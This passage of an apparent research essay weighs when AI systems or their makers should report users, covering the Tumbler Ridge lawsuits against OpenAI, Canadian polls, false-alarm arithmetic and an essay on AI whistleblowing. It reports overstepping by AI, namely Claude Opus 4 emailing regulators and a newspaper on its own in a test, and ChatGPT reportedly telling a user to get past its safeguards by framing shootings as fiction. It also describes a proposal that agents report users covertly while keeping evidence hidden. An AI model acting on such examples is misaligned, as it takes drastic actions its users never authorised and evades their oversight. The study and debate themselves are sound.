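Seven victims and relatives sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April. Thirty more plaintiffs sued at the start of September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation, a decision he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

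British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco later that month. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the suit's central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The province said any money it won would go to the community, including toward a new school.

OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' factual and legal claims. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions did not prioritize safety. He also denied the plaintiffs' claim that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, had been involved in the original decision.

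The main legal question is whether OpenAI had any duty to warn the police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, says it did. California courts require psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and Stacey argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter. In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games.

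The two sides also disagree about where the case should be heard. OpenAI argues for British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The individual plaintiffs say that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would leave some families with very little.

On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT made public on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, among other reasons, to keep the conversations sealed, but the judge noted that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest and that the provincial government opposed sealing. Her order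 did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

In a separate dispute, OpenAI has asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review a provincial privacy commissioner's order requiring the company to hand over documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The suits concern what ChatGPT told the shooter as well as OpenAI's silence, and the judge described the chatbot's responses to a troubled user as a central issue. Citing unnamed sources, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device that the shooter made on a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. People angry at OpenAI may therefore be blaming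 it for what its product did as well as for what its staff failed to do, and the public criticism does not separate the two.

### A report that led to an arrest

Press coverage in October 2026 raised the opposite concern. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faced a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. According to an arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, and people reviewed the conversation before the police became involved. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) covered the arrest. The article's headline compared Claude to a diary and described the woman ending up in handcuffs.

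If the arrest report is right, the procedure worked much as OpenAI's critics wanted in 2025. A system noticed a possible threat, people checked it, and the police found out. Nobody can know whether this prevented anything, and Tech Times presented the arrest as a warning about privacy. Two articles are weak evidence of public opinion, but they suggest that people can judge reporting a threat differently when the feared attack never happens.

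### What Canadians told pollsters

Polls include people who would never post about AI or sue a company. The most useful poll is in the Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), which has a short section on the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The institute surveyed 4,005 Canadian adults online from March 11 to 17, about a month after the shooting. It drew respondents from its own panel and weighted their answers to match the census. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points.

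The question was whether companies like OpenAI should have a legal duty to tell the Canadian authorities about "situations like this", in which someone uses a chatbot to discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics".

| Answer | All | Men 18–34 | Men 35–54 | Men 55+ | Women 18–34 | Women 35–54 | Women 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, even if only potentially illegal | 32% | 17% | 21% | 43% | 25% | 29% | 46% |
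| Yes, if it is illegal | 45% | 47% | 46% | 40% | 51% | 47% | 41% |
| No | 9% | 14% | 19% | 7% | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| Not sure | 15% | 21% | 14% | 10% | 19% | 18% | 11% |

Only 9% rejected any duty to report, but the 77% who wanted one disagreed about when it should apply. Most of them chose the stricter condition, which would require reports only of illegal activity. That condition is hard to apply because a company reading a conversation can seldom be sure that a crime has taken place. People who chose it might oppose many of the reports that a cautious company would send. The clearest support for reporting a suspicion comes from the 32% who chose the looser condition.

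Men over 55 were about two and a half times as likely as men under 35 to want companies to report potentially illegal activity, and the gap among women was nearly as wide. This may be because younger people are more likely to imagine themselves as the user, but the poll doesn't show whether that is the reason.

The wording also doesn't specify the type of crime. It could cover both a teenager asking about marijuana and a person planning a massacre, and respondents might want those cases handled very differently. Those who had Tumbler Ridge in mind were probably thinking of murder. Others may have chosen the stricter answer because they were thinking of minor offenses. If so, the poll understates support for reporting suspected violence.

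A second survey, of subscribers to the Canadian business and technology publication The Logic, did ask about violence (El Shennawy, 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report*). Asked whether they supported "the federal government requiring that chatbot companies report suspected violence", 77% said yes, 10% said no and 13% were unsure. The article describes the question as covering suspected imminent violence, which is narrower than the published wording.

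Fewer than 1% of the subscribers said they "greatly" trusted technology and social media companies to protect their data. One subscriber was uneasy about letting chatbot companies decide what counts as an imminent threat, and another doubted that the government could cope with the number of reports. People can evidently distrust a company with their data and still want it to pass some of that data to the police.

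This survey is much weaker evidence than the Angus Reid poll because its respondents were readers who chose to take part, and The Logic did not say how many there were. The matching totals of 77% are a coincidence, since the questions and samples differed. Both surveys took place in Canada within two months of the shooting, so they don't show what people elsewhere think or what Canadians will think once the memory has faded. They also covered only reports by companies, so they don't show whether people would let an AI decide on its own to report someone.

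### Should the law require companies to report threats?

Canada already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions, and internet providers to report child sexual abuse material on their systems. Supporters of a similar duty for AI companies argue that without one, each company sets its own rules. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), published by a US law journal, makes this case for the United States. It proposes child-protection law as a model because that law already requires providers to report as soon as "reasonably possible". The paper accepts that balancing safety and privacy will be hard. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, adds that keeping young people off chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behavior from a user of any age.

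In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an article for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, Robert Diab argues that these comparisons fail. AI companies have to interpret language and predict behavior with very little information. People ask chatbots for help with crime novels and video games, or vent to them, so violent words are common and real danger is hard to recognize. Even health professionals, who may know a patient's psychiatric history and access to weapons, struggle to assess threats.

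Diab expects that a legal duty to report would make this worse. A company that faces penalties for missing a threat, but not for reporting an innocent user, will report anything doubtful. The police, who already struggle with large volumes of digital evidence, would have to sort through these reports. People who use chatbots to think through painful emotions might also stop if they thought anything they wrote could bring the police to their door.

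One compromise would send reports to an independent body of threat assessors, who would decide what to pass on, much as a federal agency screens reports from banks. Diab thinks this would reduce needless police referrals and make the decisions more accountable. But companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations, and the assessors would still work from fragments. He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with the government, the police and mental-health experts.

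Other critics are more concerned about civil liberties. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may tell people from rules that make companies monitor what people tell it. He warns that users could face police investigations or worse if the threshold for reporting is too low. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026) objects that reporting rules could give the state access to private conversations without enough judicial oversight, and it wants narrow safeguards based on warrants.

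Diab's argument about missing context is strong in general, but it fits Tumbler Ridge less well. He notes that the police already knew the shooter. They had made several mental-health calls to her home and had seized guns there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. Diab concludes that the people closest to the danger knew far more than OpenAI did. But because the police had the context OpenAI lacked, a report about her might have been more useful to them than one about a stranger. And if the plaintiffs are right that human reviewers recommended a referral, the main failure was not a computer's inability to tell fiction from a plan.

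The hardest problem is where to set the threshold for reporting. Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". She thought Canada could set a minimum standard in law, but told the radio station CKOM that it would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI says it already had. OpenAI says that policy did not require a report in the Tumbler Ridge case. A law with an equally high threshold might therefore have made no difference there, while a lower threshold would bring more of the mistaken reports that Diab fears.

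### Why people's reactions are hard to interpret

Everyone who criticized OpenAI's silence already knew about the shooting. In June 2025, the company's reviewers saw an alarming account but could not be sure what its owner would do. By March 2026, eight people were dead, and the warning signs looked much clearer. In the hospital experiments by Lima and colleagues, people blamed a hospital more for the same AI error when the patient died. A fair test of opinion would describe the account as the reviewers saw it, without mentioning the shooting.

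Critics of Claude Opus 4, by contrast, knew that no real drug company was hiding deaths and no patient would suffer if Claude kept quiet, so the benefit of a report was imaginary. But the danger to users felt real to people who were thinking of giving the model access to their own files. People might have responded much more warmly if a real agent had exposed a real fraud and saved lives.

The two cases also involved different decision-makers. Claude sent its emails without asking anyone. At OpenAI, software flagged the account, but people decided what to do, and the plaintiffs blame the company and its leaders, not ChatGPT, for keeping quiet. Their anger is evidence of what people expect from a company that knows about a threat, but much weaker evidence that people want the chatbot itself to call the police or would blame it for not calling.

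People can therefore condemn both Claude's emails and OpenAI's silence without contradicting themselves. The same person could want a trained reviewer to warn the police about a possible massacre and still object when software sends a company's files to a journalist over suspected fraud. The recipient may also matter, as it does for human whistleblowers, and Claude's email went to both regulators and a news organization. The cases differ in whether anyone reported the harm, how serious it was, who made the decision and who received the information. The reactions alone don't show which of these differences mattered most.

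## Which AI responses would people regard as overreach?

People see an AI's response as overreach when they think the system had no right to make it, even if its aim was good. They may still want the result. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about the runaway train in the mine. Of the 333 who said that switching the train was impermissible, 89 also said that the agent should do it. Similarly, Aengus Lynch welcomed Claude's leak in his simulation but called it a case of AI out of control.

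Very few researchers have asked people whether a machine overstepped. Most of the evidence is judgments of blame, approval, permissibility and trust, which only partly show what people would regard as overreach.

### Six possible responses

Suppose an AI agent that keeps a company's books finds signs that its user is committing fraud. It could say nothing and carry on, warn the user, refuse to continue, tell the company's compliance department, tell the police or a newspaper, or take control by freezing payments. Evidence about a response is direct if ordinary people have judged a machine that responded that way, and indirect if they have only judged something similar.

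| Response | Evidence | What people judged | What appears untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Direct for harmful orders, indirect for silence about wrongdoing | Drones and nursing robots that carried out orders, robots that left a train alone | An AI that notices its user's crime and keeps quiet |
| Warn the user | Indirect | A robot that gave advice | An AI whose warning the user ignores |
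| Refuse | Direct | Robots and chatbots that declined requests | Refusals that cost the user something important |
| Report inside the organization | Indirect, with direct evidence absent | Human whistleblowers, AI compliance checkers | An AI that makes an internal report |
| Report outside it | Indirect, with experiments on AI absent | Human whistleblowers, AI companies that did or did not call the police | An AI that reports a real crime on its own initiative |
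| Take control | Direct for cars and nursing robots, almost absent for software | Cars that swerved into a pedestrian, robots that forced medication on a patient | A takeover that prevents harm |

Silent compliance is hard to call overreach because the agent does only what its user wants, but people can still condemn it. They judged machines more harshly than humans for carrying out a harmful order, so a designer can't avoid criticism just by making a system obedient.

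A warning is probably the safest way for an AI to object because it leaves the decision with the user. The main known risk is the warning's tone, since people disliked a robot that rebuked a student over a trivial request.

Researchers have tested refusal more thoroughly than any other form of objection. Onlookers generally approved of refusal when the request was clearly wrong, but people who imagined being the user preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal. The two groups might therefore disagree about whether the same refusal was overreach.

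There is much less evidence about reporting. People thought well of a human who took his suspicions to a compliance department, and they liked the idea of an AI that checks a company's conduct. Reactions to outside reports conflict. Most Canadians in one poll wanted AI companies to have a legal duty to report, but many developers were furious that Claude had contacted regulators in a test.

Taking control intrudes most on the user, but the evidence does not show that people always judge a machine more harshly than a person for doing it. People blamed a car's computer and a human driver about equally for wrongly taking the wheel, but they judged a nursing robot that used force more harshly than a person.

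No study has compared the six responses in one story, so it is unclear how people would rank them from least to most objectionable. The ranking might not follow how much each response disrupts the user's plans. An agent that secretly reports its user while continuing to help could seem more treacherous than one that openly refuses.

### What could turn an intervention into overreach?

Moderate evidence suggests that people regard it as overreach when an AI overrides the person affected. In all four nursing experiments, people approved less of forcing medication on an unwilling patient when a robot did it than when a human did. But those experiments could not separate an objection to overriding someone from other possible objections. People did not judge a car's computer more harshly than a human for overriding a driver, so the objection may apply mainly to decisions about someone's own body.

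There is better evidence that people think machines lack the authority to make grave decisions. Bigman and Gray found this for decisions in surgery, parole, driving and war. Chen and Xie asked participants to explain their answers and used a language model to sort the explanations by theme. When the story described a robot and did not mention its programmers, objections to a machine making life-or-death decisions appeared in 7.6% of the explanations. One participant wrote that someone would die whatever the robot did, "but it should not be its choice". This participant objected to giving the robot the decision, which is different from wanting it to stand by.

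Susienka, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, gives a moral reason for the same objection. When a court sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, the person deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for them. If so, an AI that reports a suspicion may be easier to accept than one that takes control, because a human still decides what happens next.

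The evidence that people would regard a breach of confidence as overreach is weaker, and all of it is indirect. People are less willing to report relatives than strangers, and at least one critic called Claude a rat. But some Canadians who distrusted technology companies with their data still wanted those companies to report suspected violence. No experiment seems to have varied what an AI had promised its user.

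We also know little about what people think of an AI acting on weak evidence. The Canadians who wanted a duty to report disagreed about whether it should cover conduct that was only potentially illegal, and critics of Claude feared that it would mistake innocent work for a crime. Researchers do not appear to have tested how sure people think an AI should be before it intervenes. The practical case for caution is much stronger than the evidence from public opinion, because false alarms accumulate.

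### How many alarms would be real?

The earlier example of rare crimes assumed a system that wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. Most alarms would still be false at half that rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000,000 chatbot conversations contain a real threat of violence, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

- True alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
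- False alarms: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

The detector flags about 53 innocent conversations for every real threat. For nine in ten alarms to be real, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 95,000 innocent conversations.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the chatbot shows a message with the number of a crisis line, the 5,000 people can ignore it, but if the police visit, they have to explain a joke or a short story to an officer. Someone could reasonably accept the message and reject the visit, even though the evidence is the same.

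Human review would greatly reduce the number of false reports. Suppose reviewers pass on 90% of the real threats they see and 2% of the false alarms. The police would then receive about 86 real threats and 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the reports would be right. But the detector and the reviewers together would miss 14 or 15 of the 100 threats, and reviewers would have read about 5,000 innocent conversations.

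If one conversation in 100 contained a real threat, about two-thirds of the same detector's alerts would be correct. An AI that audits accounts already under suspicion may therefore have better grounds for a report than one that scans everybody's messages.

Dilemma stories give readers the facts, so their answers show what people think a machine should do when it is certain. A real agent also has to notice that something is wrong, decide whether the evidence is good enough, and guess what its intervention will achieve.

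Stories also describe one decision at a time. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* discusses whether designers should judge an artificial agent's choices individually or consider the expected effects of all choices by agents of the same type. The two approaches can give different answers about reporting, because the detector that catches the 95 real threats also flags about 5,000 innocent conversations.

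### The case for AI whistleblowing

The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI companies should give the systems working inside them a channel for reporting misconduct and train them to use it. The systems would report what they come across while doing other jobs, so companies would not build special informers. As these systems take over more of a company's research, its employees may no longer know enough about the daily work to notice a theft or a broken safety rule. Human whistleblowers can also lose their jobs and reputations.

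In the essay's main example, a company asks an agent to speed up its training process. While reading the code, the agent finds that an outside account can access unreleased models. It traces the change to its user, who has also switched off the security alerts and added an unexplained route for sending data out of the company. The agent reports this internally without telling the user. Warning the user would be useless because it would tip off the likely thief.

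To limit false alarms, the essay also recommends that an agent investigate before reporting. For example, an agent that sees someone has removed three safety tests should not file a report if it finds that two senior engineers approved the change and better tests replaced the old ones. Investigating first would probably make mistaken reports less common, but the essay acknowledges that AI systems could still produce enough of them to make the real cases hard to find.

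A report made through an internal channel may seem less like overreach, because the company has authorized such reports and the people who receive them can ask for an explanation. The essay adds that the loss of privacy would probably be small, because the agent uses only the access it already has and AI companies already plan extensive monitoring. This only partly answers the privacy concern, since an employee may be happy for an assistant to read old conversations to help with a task and still feel betrayed if it uses them as evidence.

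To avoid alerting a suspect, the agent might finish the task as usual while recording its evidence where the user can't see it. The essay warns that a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use the same hidden workspace for its own schemes, so the company's monitors would need access to it.

Reporting outside the company is harder to defend than reporting internally, because a mistaken report to a regulator could expose confidential information and bring unwarranted scrutiny. But internal channels can fail if the wrongdoers run the company. The essay leaves open whether an AI should contact the police when it has no approved channel. It also quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes whistleblowing as "unintended behavior" and advises against giving the model both powerful tools and information that looks like evidence of serious institutional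 wrongdoing.

### Would one AI's act damage trust in the rest?

Even a justified report could do harm if it made people suspicious of every AI. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied moral spillover, in which people's judgment of one individual changes how they see a whole group. Participants read about a human or AI assistant whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant disrupted everyone else's work by deliberately downloading malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

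In the first experiment, 720 participants rated either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants rated both AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | After ordinary work | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
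| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, sabotage damaged the reputations of both the AI and the human assistant, and the two changes did not differ significantly (p = .07). In the second, sabotage by one AI lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but sabotage by one human had almost no effect on their opinion of humanity. After the AI's sabotage, people also thought AIs deserved less moral concern (3.65 against 4.28).

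Manoli and colleagues call this difference a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. The term can mislead because it refers only to how much opinions changed. Opinions of AIs started higher and so had further to fall, and even after reading about the sabotage, people thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally (3.61 against 4.15).

The experiments don't show that a report to the police would have the same effect, because they didn't measure trust and the assistant was a selfish saboteur rather than a whistleblower. A mistaken report may be closer to the errors that Longoni and colleagues studied in 13 earlier experiments. They found that when an AI made a mistake in a government welfare program, people generalized it to other AIs more than they generalized a human's mistake to other humans.

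Silence may also cause spillover. If people think an AI behaved immorally by ignoring a planned murder, they may think worse of other AIs too. The experiments therefore give designers a reason to avoid responses that people consider wrong, but they don't show which responses those are.

### Do people want AI to follow different rules?

If people want a machine to act differently from a human in the same situation, designers have to decide which standard to use. Markus Kneer, who studies AI ethics at the University of Graz, calls such a difference a value fork. In a 2025 abstract for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Seminar*, he gives an example in which people prefer that a human follow a moral rule but that an AI produce the best total outcome.

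The public does not always want machines to maximize good outcomes. In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), Kneer and Viehoff used stories about dividing scarce resources. According to Chen and Xie, people were more likely to want an AI to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than to want a human to do so.

Chen and Xie object that comparing a human with a machine leaves out the people who designed the machine. They tested this with four versions of the mining story. Participants judged the repairman, the robot, a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers' decision about how to program it. None of the participants learned what the agent had decided.

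| Who participants judged | Switching is permissible | Agent should switch, or engineers should program it to |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The answers for the repairman and the robot did not differ reliably. But mentioning the programmers reduced support for the robot switching the train by 10.4 percentage points (p = .008). Support was lower still when people judged the engineers themselves (p = .001).

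Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming turns one tragic choice into a rule for every future case, which may trouble people more than the choice itself. Or mentioning the engineers may remind people that someone decided to put a machine in charge. The experiment can't separate them. The evidence that people are stricter about programmed robots than about humans is mixed. Fewer participants permitted the programmed robot to switch the train than permitted the repairman to (p = .027), but their judgments of what each should do differed by only 4.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = .23).

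The experiment also doesn't refute Kneer and Viehoff. As Chen and Xie acknowledge, Kneer and Viehoff expected people to judge humans and machines similarly in dilemmas where most people already favor the sacrifice. Adding programmers to a story about scarce resources would better test whether the fork between judgments of humans and machines disappears.

People's judgments of AI reporting could depend heavily on whether they think about the designers. Someone who imagines that an AI decided on its own to call the police may judge it differently after learning that a company wrote the rule. At least one developer who attacked Claude Opus 4 also criticized the company behind it. But people might prefer a rule that the company published in advance to a decision that the AI made alone. Chen and Xie's results do not show which reaction would be stronger, since their story was about killing one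 person to save four.

### Should public intuitions bind designers?

The best argument for following public opinion is that AI systems affect people who had no part in designing them. A company that ignores those people's moral views substitutes its own, and it may build something they refuse to use.

An experiment can only show what people think. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) applies the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about how people behave cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. For example, a poll may find that 77% of people want AI companies to report threats. To conclude that companies should report them, we must also assume something like "companies should do what most people want", which no poll can prove.

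Some philosophers doubt that moral intuitions are reliable. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments for this doubt that appeal to the evolutionary origins of our values. If people feel that harmful action is worse than harmful inaction because that feeling helped their ancestors get along, the strength of the feeling may be poor evidence that the distinction matters morally. The argument goes too far if it discredits every moral belief, including the belief that saving lives is good, so designers cannot use it alone to decide which intuitions to ignore.

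Disagreement is a more immediate difficulty. MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarizes a 2025 paper by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on three ways of giving AI systems values. Developers can collect moral opinions from many people, train a model on human ratings of its answers, or give it a written set of principles. Schuster and Kilov argue that when reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose it. Even people who agree that companies should report users' threats, for example, disagree about how serious or certain a threat has to be.

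Despite these objections, the experiments can help a company deciding whether its AI should call the police to predict who will be angry and why. But predicting blame doesn't establish who deserves it. People blamed a hospital's AI more for the same error when the patient died, so a company can expect more anger after a death. That doesn't mean the decision was worse, because nobody knew the outcome when the AI made it.

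Confusing the two can lead to unfair decisions. Kneer mentions the "retribution gap", the philosopher John Danaher's term for cases in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a machine, but no one is a suitable target. A company could satisfy that desire by naming one employee as responsible for everything its AI does, which might make the public less angry but wouldn't make the employee any more guilty.

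Some intuitions also deserve more weight than others. The care home residents who feared the nursing robot pointed out that nobody could negotiate with it, and designers can examine and act on that reason. In one mining experiment, however, the difference in blame between robots and humans disappeared when the story mentioned the single miner instead of the side rail. A preference that depends on such a small change in wording is a poor basis for a rule about when a machine may intervene.
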